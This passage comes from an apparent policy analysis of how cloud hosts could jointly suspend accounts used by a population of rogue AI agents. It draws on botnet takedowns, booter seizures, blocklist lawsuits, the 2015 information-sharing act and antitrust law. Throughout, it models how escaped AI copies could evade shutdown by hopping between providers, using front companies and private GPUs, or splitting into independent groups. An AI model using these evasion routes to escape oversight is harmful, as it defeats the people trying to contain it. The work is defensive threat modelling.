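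The fall was large because several botnets depended on a single host. The hijacked computers looked for their controllers only at McColo's addresses, so Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect new computers. On November 15, however, a reseller reconnected McColo through Telia, a large European network. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but the botnets had already started sending spam again, so one careless supplier could have undone the takedown.

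Controllers in this case also changed providers before and after the suspension. Many had moved to McColo from Atrivo, another American host that had recently gone offline, and some of their functions were soon moving to Russia. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers then built sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or held back capacity to avoid exposing another host.

A rogue AI population may have no controller to cut off, because each copy can make its own decisions. The nearest equivalents to a controller would be a shared wallet or a server that passes messages. In the five-host case, suspending the accounts at A and B would stop most of the population's income, but the models at C and D would keep running until their rent was due.

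### Leaving one path open

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, had no fixed controller address. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and use it to send new instructions.

Defenders could calculate the list too. An alliance later called the Conficker Working Group, which included Microsoft, security researchers and domain-name registries, tried to register or block each day's names in advance. It had to block every name, because the worm's author needed only one. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the worm's author still updated nearly a million computers in February 2009.

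The updated worm would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread across about 110 top-level domains, such as .com or a country's own ending. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. Piscitello (2010) reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some national registries would not block names without a court order. He concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because the worm's author can always add more names and registries. The update also let infected computers exchange files directly, without using a domain name.

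Even so, nearly all the members the Rendon Group interviewed said their group had kept Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet. They were judging their own work, but *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a later study, partly supports them by reporting that the attackers had abandoned Conficker. Nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the defenders had taken over the domain names it used.

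This was possible because defenders could work out from Conficker's code which domain names it would use next, but nobody can calculate where a rogue AI agent will rent its next machine. Cutting off communication also made infected computers fairly harmless, since they could no longer reach Conficker's author. Hosts would have to stop the copies of an AI agent directly, because an isolated copy could continue working.

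### Withdrawing service one company at a time

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, lost its suppliers at different times. In August 2022 an activist whom its users had targeted began campaigning for technology companies to drop it. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) tracked the results in *No Easy Way Out*, using the forum's posts and estimates of its web traffic.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Result |
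|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Cloudflare stops protecting the forum against attacks | Activity falls by about 20%, and the forum continues at a Russian domain |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, which protected the Russian domain, withdraws | Visitors move to the forum's other domains |
| September 15 | DiamWall, the next protection company, withdraws | All the domains are down by September 18 |
| September 27 | The forum returns | It runs for almost a month |
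| October 23 | Zayo, a large network operator, blocks it | The forum is silent for a week |
| October 30 | The forum returns again | It stays online, with one serious disruption in December |

After each withdrawal, the forum's owner could look for another supplier. He had a full backup and eventually hosted the forum with a company he had founded. About half of the forum's activity never came back. The forum lost roughly 87% of its casual users but kept half of its core members.

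The campaign faded sooner than the forum did. Supporters posted nearly 900 tweets on August 25, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none two weeks after that. When the forum returned, few people were still asking companies to drop it. Hosts could likewise lose interest after a successful joint suspension, just as the surviving AIs began opening new accounts. The Conficker Working Group's members recommended planning for a long fight from the start and hiring two or three people to keep track of the work.

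Kiwi Farms might have survived even if its suppliers had all withdrawn service at once, since the owner would still have had his backup. Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against separate suppliers can remove such a community unless somebody also stops the people who maintain it. In a rogue AI population, any surviving copy might be able to do that maintenance.

### Seizing many sites on one day

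Police have tried acting at the same time against many "booters", websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's connection with traffic. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. On May 5, 2023, police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured how quickly the sites returned and how the number of attacks changed.

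| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that returned | 25 of 48 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Attacks often decline around Christmas, so the seizures may have caused only part of the first fall. The nine operators that police targeted twice reopened a median of only one hour after registering a new domain, so the different results don't mean that the operators had become slower.

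Booter services recovered quickly from simultaneous police action because police had mainly seized domain names, and an operator who still had the software only needed a new name. Suspending a rogue agent's account would do more damage, since the agent would also lose the machine, its files and any money that no other copy could reach. However, a copy with its own weights and funds would be in much the same position as a booter operator who still had the software.

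The operators also seem to have moved away from suppliers that cooperated with the police. American companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave, but only 69% in the second. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from 13 domains, but the direction of the change is consistent with the model of provider hopping.

Other results depended on human behaviour. The reopened sites had 80–90% fewer visits, partly because customers had to find them again. Some operators left the market, and one wrote that the income had become too risky. Rogue agents would lose customers only if they sold their work openly, and the threat of prison might not deter them.

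Britain's National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which showed warnings to people who registered. Visits to these sites largely stopped about a week after their peak. A decoy host that asked no questions could similarly attract agents looking for a host that doesn't take part in joint suspensions, and would make every lenient host riskier for them to use.

### Whether it is easy to stop agents paying for compute

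These cases concern operators who could find new suppliers. AI safety researchers disagree about how easily society could prevent rogue agents from doing so.

The argument that a population of rogue AI agents would be easy to stop starts from its need to get computing power from someone, even if it can hide its crimes. Stopping every online fraud is very hard, but companies that rent out advanced chips can check who is paying. A larger population needs more chips and leaves more evidence. If governments took the threat seriously, they could also tighten the rules for every seller, leaving the agents with far fewer chips than lawful AI companies have.

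METR's threat model also makes the opposing argument that there are too many other ways to buy, such as through shops or front companies. Some countries might also keep their rules loose to attract business. And if the agents divided themselves into hundreds of groups with separate finances and security, discovering one would reveal little about the rest.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Checks on buyers could keep rogue agents from getting a large share of the world's chips but still leave them enough to survive. Even researchers who doubt that the agents could be eliminated tend to accept that the agents' scale could be limited.

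Checks on buyers would constrain the largest models most. The smaller model in Palisade's tests needs only one A100, and renting one looks like an ordinary purchase. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up 5 terabytes. Just holding it in memory would require 64 H100 chips, in eight servers connected closely enough to work together. Fewer companies can supply that, and a small host would notice the order.

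In terms of the model above, the optimists expect nearly all attempts to get hardware to go to sellers who check, and nearly all of those attempts to fail. A few long-lasting exceptions could change the result. Suppose 80% of attempts go to members, 18% to hold-outs and 2% to private premises, where front companies run GPUs for 100 days before anyone finds them. R would rise from 0.68 to 1.62. If only 0.5% of attempts went to private premises and 19.5% to hold-outs, R would be about 0.92, and the population would still shrink. Buying and installing a GPU takes more money and effort than opening an account, so the lower share may be more realistic.

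Chips might one day be designed to run only with a valid licence, even on private premises. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A related idea is chips that measure how much computing they do. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these, and that they would take another four years to become widespread. Until then, agents could keep using older chips.

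## Lawsuits and liability shields

Some customers caught in a joint suspension will be innocent, and one may sue. Suppose a small animation studio rents servers from host A and pays in cryptocurrency. It bought the currency at the same exchange as the rogue agents, so its payment came from a wallet that C had reported. The operator of the hosts' shared list published the wallet. A found the match and suspended the studio, which then missed a deadline and lost a client.

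The studio could sue C for supplying a wrong indicator, the list's operator for publishing it, or A for acting on it. Most of the relevant decisions come from the United States, where the likely claims and defences are as follows.

| Defendant | Likely claims | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| C, which reported the wallet | Defamation, interference with contract | Truth, opinion, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
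| The list's operator | Defamation, interference with contract | The same, plus section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act |
| A, which suspended the account | Breach of contract | Terms of service, section 230(c)(2) |

Defamation is a false statement of fact to someone else that damages a person's reputation. Interference with contract generally requires that the defendant knew of a contract and deliberately and wrongfully disrupted it. C has good answers to both claims if it reported only that the wallet had paid for 40 accounts with the same start-up script. That statement is true, and C may never have heard of the studio. C would face much more risk if it named the studio or called it a front for a rogue AI.

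The list's operator is at greater risk of being sued because it publishes to many hosts and knows that they may refuse customers as a result. A's liability depends mainly on its contract with the studio. If the terms allow A to suspend an account on reasonable suspicion of abuse, A may have complied with the contract even though the suspicion was wrong. Cloud contracts commonly limit damages to about what the customer paid over the previous year.

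### e360 v. Spamhaus

The best-known lawsuit against a blocklist operator arose from a list of people and companies, so it is more relevant to shared customer lists than most disputes over IP addresses are. Spamhaus kept a register of spammers that at least three internet providers had removed for breaking their terms. In December 2003 it added e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, and its owner, David Linhardt. e360 said no provider had ever removed it, and sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and interference with its contracts and prospective business.

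Spamhaus, a British organisation, answered the complaint and objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it. It then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself, although the judge warned its lawyer that it would certainly lose. In September 2006 the judge awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by Linhardt. He also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 again without clear and convincing evidence that it had broken US law.

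Writing for three judges in *E360 INSIGHT v. the Spamhaus Project*, Ripple (2007) upheld the default judgment on appeal but threw out the damages and the order. Linhardt's statement did not show that the profits he claimed had ever been likely. The order was too broad because Spamhaus listed companies for breaking providers' terms, and the trial judge had no basis for replacing that standard with his own. Ripple added that an order forbidding future statements raises difficult free speech questions.

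The second round concerned damages. Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, recounts that e360 raised its estimate of its loss to $135 million, then lowered it to $122 million and finally, in closing argument, to $30 million. The trial judge found only one month's payments from three customers credible and awarded $27,002. The appeal court cut this to $3 because e360 had shown its revenue from those customers but not its profit.

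Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory, and financially it was. But no court in the case decided whether the listing was accurate, because Spamhaus had given up its chance to argue the point. Techdirt's *e360's $11 Million Win Against Spamhaus… Now Reduced To Just $3* (2011) calls the suit silly because a spam list is an opinion, not a fact. The judges never ruled on that argument either. Hamilton noted that Spamhaus blocked no email itself and only supplied a list that others used, but he was explaining why its staff would know little about e360's losses.

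The rule on profits would hurt the studio too. If the lost client would have paid $12,000 and the studio saved $9,000 by not hiring freelancers, its loss is $3,000. If the studio pays A $100 a month and its contract limits damages to a year's fees, it can recover at most $1,200, which is probably less than a lawyer would cost. A host therefore has more to fear from the cost of defending a lawsuit than from the damages, and an innocent customer with a good case may have no practical way to sue.

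### Earlier suits against MAPS and SpamCop

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) ran the Realtime Blackhole List, which Rand and Vixie had started. Companies on the list asked courts for emergency orders to get off it. InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* reported in November 2000 that Exactis, a bulk email company, had won a temporary order forbidding MAPS to list its servers. The polling company Harris Interactive asked for a similar order and failed. According to InternetNews' *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*, Harris had at first also sued America Online, Microsoft and Qwest, so companies that rely on a list can become defendants along with its operator.

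Media3, a hosting company, objected to being described as "spam-friendly" on MAPS's Realtime Blackhole List. In January 2001, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order its removal from the list, partly because the description appeared to be accurate (McCullagh, 2001, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*). MAPS still agreed to remove Media3's servers in a settlement, according to ClickZ's *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case*, which also mentions an agreement with Harris a week earlier. A listed company with enough money to keep suing may therefore get off a list without proving that the listing was wrong. A shared list of rogue accounts would be open to the same pressure, including from shell companies that the agents run, since these could hire lawyers too.

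SpamCop is the closest parallel to C, because it sent complaints about spam to the internet providers concerned. ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Denied Injunction in Case Against SpamCop* reports that a bulk mailer asked a judge to stop most of these complaints, and that she refused because SpamCop forwarded them unaltered. US law broadly protects an online service that passes on what somebody else wrote. This decision would help C less, since C would be writing its own report about its own customers. A list operator that forwarded C's report unchanged would be in a better position than one that added a verdict.

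### Section 230(c)(2) and a rival's motives

Under Section 230(c)(2)(A), an online service is not liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material.

In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied part (B) to security software. Zango distributed a program that showed advertisements, and Kaspersky's software blocked it as potentially harmful. The court held that Kaspersky was immune from Zango's suit because it gave its users a means of filtering. The operator of a shared list could argue that it does the same for hosts.

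The same court limited this protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). The two companies sold competing security programs, and Malwarebytes had begun to flag Enigma's products as potentially unwanted. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. The court ruled that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover a competitor's product blocked for anticompetitive reasons, and let the case continue. It did not find that Malwarebytes had acted from that motive.

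This matters for hosts because they compete. E resells computing capacity, possibly A's, so it may be both A's customer and its rival. If A suspended all of E's machines to stop 20 rogue accounts, E could allege that A was trying to take its honest customers. A would then have to defend its motives in court instead of getting the case dismissed at the start. Evidence from C and the other hosts would help A show that it acted to stop the rogue accounts.

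When the dispute returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2023, the court also narrowed the opinion defence. It held that a security company makes a factual claim, which a court can test, when it calls a rival's software "malicious" and a "threat". A label such as "confirmed rogue AI account" would probably count as a factual claim too. Hosts would be safer if they shared what they had observed, stated how confident they were, and let the recipient draw the conclusion.

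Section 230(c)(2) would less clearly protect A's suspension. Congress had offensive content in mind, and renting out a machine is different from displaying a customer's posts. A could argue that the model's weights and scripts are objectionable material, but a judge might answer that A had stopped supplying a service the studio had paid for, rather than restricting access to material. A's terms of service are therefore the more dependable defence.

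### What a wrongful suspension can cost

In February 2026 Google restricted users who had reached its Gemini models through OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The Indian Express (2026) reports that paying subscribers complained of losing access without warning or explanation. Some said they had also lost linked services such as Gmail and Google Workspace.

Varun Mohan, who spoke for Google, said that "malicious usage" had greatly worsened the service for other customers and that the company had to shut off that usage quickly. He acknowledged that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to regain access, though he said capacity was limited. Google only partly confirmed the complaints, so it remains unclear how many people lost their email or for how long.

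A subscriber who loses access to an AI model can use a competitor's the same day. Losing an email account does much more damage, because customers write to that address and other companies send password resets to it. The user may also need it to appeal the suspension. The breach of terms concerned one product, but most of the reported harm came from losing the others. A host could avoid this by suspending only the machines and keys connected with the abuse and leaving the customer's email and billing pages open.

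A joint suspension could be worse than the suspensions these users reported, because these users could still turn to other companies. In both cases, a customer who can't prove lost profits can expect to recover little in court. A quick appeal to a person who can restore the account would probably help most customers more than the right to sue.

OpenClaw's creator contrasted Google's approach with Anthropic's, saying that Anthropic contacted him about problems. Anthropic had just changed its terms to forbid the same kind of use. A warning gives honest users time to stop, but a host could not safely warn a suspected rogue agent.

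### What counts as a threat indicator under the 2015 Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to reduce the legal risk of exchanging warnings. Companies may share "cyber threat indicators" with one another or with the federal government, and no court may hear a claim against them for doing so if they follow the Act's rules. The Act overrides other laws that would forbid the sharing, and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this override as critical to companies' confidence. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption. Unlike the banks' safe harbour, it requires no registration.

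Everything depends on the definitions. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as:

- scanning a network for weaknesses
- a flaw, or a method of getting past a security control
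- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the remote control of hijacked machines
- the harm an attack has caused
- any other attribute of the threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it.

Under the Act, an action that only breaks consumer terms of service or a consumer licence is not a threat. If Google's OpenClaw users had done nothing but use a forbidden tool, Google could not have relied on the Act to send their account names to other companies. Google might reply that their traffic had affected the service's availability by degrading it for everyone else. It would then have to show that this amounted to an unauthorised effort to harm the service.

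Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information about a specific individual if it knows that the information isn't directly related to the threat. It can review each record or use software to remove such information. Because the requirement depends on what the company knows at the time, it doesn't necessarily lose the protection through an honest oversight. If C reported a machine that was attacking a website, it could include the machine's address and the attack script, but would normally have to delete the name and home address of a person whose stolen card had paid the bill.

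### Two accounts tested against the definition

Suppose one of C's accounts pays with stolen funds. The Act is about attacks on computers, not theft. If the agents broke into a shop's database to get the card details, C could argue that the payment token is an attribute of that attack. If they bought the card details from a criminal, or persuaded an accountant by email to send them money, the connection with an attack on a computer is weaker. C may know only that the card's owner has disputed the charge, not how the thief got the card details. The strongest indicators would be traces of any attacks the account had made since.

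The second account belongs to a rogue agent that pays with money it has earned and has not harmed or tried to harm any system. It runs a public model such as Qwen, which anyone may download. Its false name breaches C's terms. The exclusion for consumer terms may not apply, since C's contract might be a business contract, but a threat still requires an action that may lead to an attack. If C argued that an AI agent outside anyone's control might attack something at any time, a court would probably want more specific evidence, because that reasoning would make almost any unattended program a threat.

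The answer could change if the agent's weights had been stolen. Taking weights from a developer's servers is an attack on the confidentiality of information, and a hash of the weights would help to identify that attack. A court might accept the same argument for a copy that had escaped on its own.

Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence on attacks. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that one could make a good case that the law's 2015 definitions already cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add new kinds of information to them, such as signs of distillation attacks, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The definitions fit a rogue agent with a paid-up account no better than they fit a distillation attack.

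### Whether the Act protects the suspension

The Act protects C when it sends a valid indicator and A when it receives one, but it doesn't clearly protect A for suspending the studio. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists exemptions for sharing information and for monitoring a company's own systems, but none for cutting off a customer.

A's best argument is that suspending an account is a "defensive measure", which the Act allows a company to take on its own systems to protect its rights or property. However, the provision that bars lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing but not defensive measures. The definition also excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems or data without their consent, so a suspension that keeps the studio's files intact has a better chance of qualifying than a termination that deletes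 them. The Act leaves contracts and terms of service in force, so the studio could still sue A for breaching them.

Receiving an indicator creates no duty to act on it. If A ignored C's warning and the agents went on to defraud somebody, the victim couldn't use the Act to hold A responsible.

### The expiry date of December 11, 2026

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has not agreed on a long renewal.

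| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original term ended and the Act lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After a second lapse, President Trump signed an extension to September 30 |
| September 2, 2026 | He signed a stopgap funding law that extended it to December 11 |

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A consortium of hosts would be a new organisation, and it would have to write contracts and build software under a protection that might end within months.

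The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years. According to MeriTalk (2026), the renewal would also add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. The definition wouldn't by itself make a peaceful rogue agent count as a cybersecurity threat. The Senate version doesn't include the renewal, and 35 business groups asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep it in the final bill (Starks, 2026).

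The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. He will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects largely to past work on disinformation by CISA, a government agency that shares the Act's initials. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, blames Paul for the delay.

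The Act's future was still unsettled in early December 2026. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the defence bill was unfinished and that the White House had asked for another stopgap until March 31. Congress could use that stopgap to extend the Act again. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, so Paul should lose his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension.

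Indicators that C shares before the Act expires stay protected afterwards. If C sends the same wallet addresses during a lapse, it has to rely on its contracts and the ordinary defences to defamation, unless Congress makes the next renewal retroactive, as it did in February.

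## Competition law and joint refusals to serve

If all five hosts agreed to cut off the animation studio, it could sue them under competition law (antitrust law in the US) as well as for breach of contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. One such agreement is a group boycott, in which several companies, usually competitors, agree not to deal with someone.

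Companies that only exchange facts are much safer. Suppose C reports a wallet, and A and B both find that the studio paid from it. A's analyst thinks the account is rogue and suspends it, while B asks the studio for an invoice and keeps the account open. A and B have shared information but decided separately. If they had promised C to suspend every account that paid from the wallet, they would have agreed to refuse service, even if each might have suspended the studio anyway.

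A company that wins an antitrust suit recovers three times its loss. The studio could therefore claim $9,000 for its $3,000 in lost profit, instead of the $1,200 its contract allows. If 300 innocent customers each lost $3,000, a class action would be worth $2.7 million.

### Automatic condemnation and the rule of reason

US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal "per se". The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and harmed the plaintiff, and the court won't consider a business justification.

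For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as lower costs or a better product. The plaintiff usually has to show that the defendants are powerful enough to harm the market as a whole. The studio would have difficulty showing this because its clients can still choose among many other studios. It would therefore want the court to treat the suspension as a per se violation, as courts have done with some group boycotts but not others.

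### Three boycott cases

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress and textile makers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the makers could not band together to punish copying, even if copying was unlawful. Hosts therefore couldn't defend a boycott just by proving that its targets had committed fraud. But the Guild's members were protecting their own sales from cheaper copies, whereas hosts that removed rogue AIs would lose paying customers.

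*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is closer to a joint suspension, because the plaintiff lost a service he needed to do business. Harold Silver's two Texas firms traded securities over private telephone wires to members of the Exchange. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. He blamed the disconnection for the failure of one of the firms.

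The U.S. Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be a per se violation. The Exchange had a possible defence because a federal statute required it to police its members. But the Court ruled that the statute could not justify a boycott when the Exchange had refused to tell Silver the charges or let him answer them. No comparable statute requires hosts to police their customers, so hosts couldn't rely on this defence even if they gave the studio a fair hearing.

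The Court held that the Exchange's members acted collectively when they obeyed its orders, as they had promised to do when they joined, even though they had not discussed Silver among themselves. A host likewise could not escape liability by pointing out that it signed the scheme's rules a year before anyone had heard of the studio. The Court also found it irrelevant that members still traded with Silver in other ways. Leaving a customer's email and billing pages open would reduce the harm, but the suspension would still be joint.

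In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court limited when a joint refusal to deal is automatically illegal, or illegal per se. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, in 1978 without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the ordinary price but lost its yearly rebate of about $10,000. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as a per se violation. It also held that a hearing can't save a boycott that is illegal per se, and that the lack of one can't make a lawful refusal illegal.

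The Court listed common features of the boycotts it had condemned automatically. They generally aimed to disadvantage a competitor, often by cutting it off from something it needed to compete. The companies behind them were frequently dominant, and the boycotts usually had no plausible efficiency justification. A boycott can be illegal per se without having all of these features.

Suspending suspected rogue accounts would share some of these features. A and B are very large, and few online businesses can operate without servers. But neither the rogue agents nor the studio competes with the hosts, and a joint suspension could reduce losses from fraud. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason. Automatic condemnation would be more likely if the hosts agreed to stop dealing with E, which competes with A for customers, or to cut off a customer that rents GPUs from C to sell an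 AI service that competes with A's.

In *Northwest*, the Court would have been more willing to condemn the expulsion if the cooperative had held market power or controlled something essential to competition. Expelling E from the scheme would carry a similar risk of being condemned if no host could control fraud without the shared indicators.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock to Cybersecurity* (2014) quotes their view that "properly designed" sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* explains that the agencies consider such data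 highly technical and very different from information about future prices or output. National Law Review reports that the agencies also warned companies against using the exchange as a cover for limiting competition.

C's hash of a start-up script fits this description well. C's wallet addresses fit less well because they identify customers, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists customer information among the competitively sensitive kinds that the statement did not focus on. The statement is about exchanging information, so it offers little support for an agreement to suspend anyone. It also describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) notes that the statement provides no safe harbour, so the studio could still sue.

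The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is stronger because it also applies in private lawsuits. It allows companies to exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, and to help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The hosts might argue that suspending linked accounts together counts as this kind of help. But under a separate clause, the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists.

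The exemption would therefore cover C's warning about accounts that had attacked a computer, but probably not a promise by the other hosts to suspend those accounts. A few wallets tied to an attack probably would not count as a customer list, but E's complete sign-up records probably would. Like the rest of the Act, the exemption depends on a narrow definition of a cybersecurity threat and could soon expire.

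### No replacement for the collaboration guidelines

From 2000, companies planning a joint project could consult FTC and DOJ guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance for Business*, the agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal.

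On February 23, 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidelines on competitor collaboration should contain, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports. The comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement since, so hosts have to rely on the court decisions.

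The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia, who can bring their own antitrust cases, submitted comments opposing exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They would accept a restriction on competition if it is a subordinate part of a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Hosts could argue that simultaneous suspension meets this test, because rogue agents would escape if one host acted before the others. That is a good argument for coordinating the timing of suspensions, but a weaker one for requiring every host to reach the same decision on every account.

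The 2014 statement may also change. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that in September 2026 the administration was considering whether to update it for threats from AI. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said no AI company had yet asked his office for a meeting.

Hosts could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which sets out how the department would respond to a particular plan. The letter wouldn't bind a court, though a judge might find it persuasive.

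### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also bans "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes how EU officials rely on this broader wording to investigate shared pricing software. If C told the other hosts that it would suspend the studio at noon and they did the same, Article 101 might still apply even though they had promised each other nothing.

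Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging commercially sensitive information can break competition rules by itself. One company's disclosure may be enough if a competitor accepts it without objecting. C should therefore report the wallet and the abuse but leave out what the customer pays and how many GPUs it plans to rent.

A restriction on competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; go no further than necessary; and leave substantial competition in place. Hosts would find it easier to justify a short suspension of accounts linked by strong evidence than a permanent ban on anyone who had used a listed wallet.

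In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a comparable database, a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' credit records. It accepted such registers in principle if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied a record, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. The hosts might fail the first condition because of A and B's size. The second condition would stop D from checking whether two warnings both came from C, unless the list's operator recorded the sources and told D only whether they were independent.

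### Is the fear of antitrust law overstated?

In autumn 2026, AI developers and antitrust officials argued over whether competing developers need an exemption to cooperate on safety. The dispute began with proposals to slow AI development, but the arguments also apply to suspending accounts.

Several officials thought companies were exaggerating the antitrust obstacle. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, a lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. For hosts, the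 case against an exemption is convincing on sharing facts, because the 2014 statement and the 2015 Act already support such sharing.

Private lawsuits are a reason for more caution. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs rely only on press reports and executives' public statements, and treat a request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. No court has yet tested these claims. But hosts that announced a joint suspension would likewise be publishing evidence of an agreement, and defending a lawsuit could be costly even if they won.

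Safety is also an awkward defence. One of the Chamber's experts cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The expert argued that the decision may prevent courts from weighing other kinds of benefits against a loss of competition. Hosts would do better to claim benefits that count as competitive, such as lower fraud losses and more GPUs for honest customers.

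The opposing argument is that large companies could use a safety scheme against their rivals. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request a ruse. Another of the Chamber's experts said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Even so, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption by October, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

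A and B could burden smaller hosts without boycotting them. Suppose they required every member to keep a review team on duty around the clock, at a cost of $500,000 a year. With 600,000 accounts, A would pay less than a dollar per account, while C, with 2,000, would pay $250. C would have to raise its prices or leave the scheme, and A could then tell customers that C was unsafe. A and B might also be quicker to list customers whose AI products compete with their own. Giving small hosts votes on the rules and letting an outside body review disputed listings would make both tactics harder.

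These risks justify careful design more than inaction. Existing statutes would only partly help. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as incomplete the protection for agreements between AI rivals, including under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. That act might help hosts build a shared detector, but suspending customers isn't research.

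### Four designs ranked by antitrust risk

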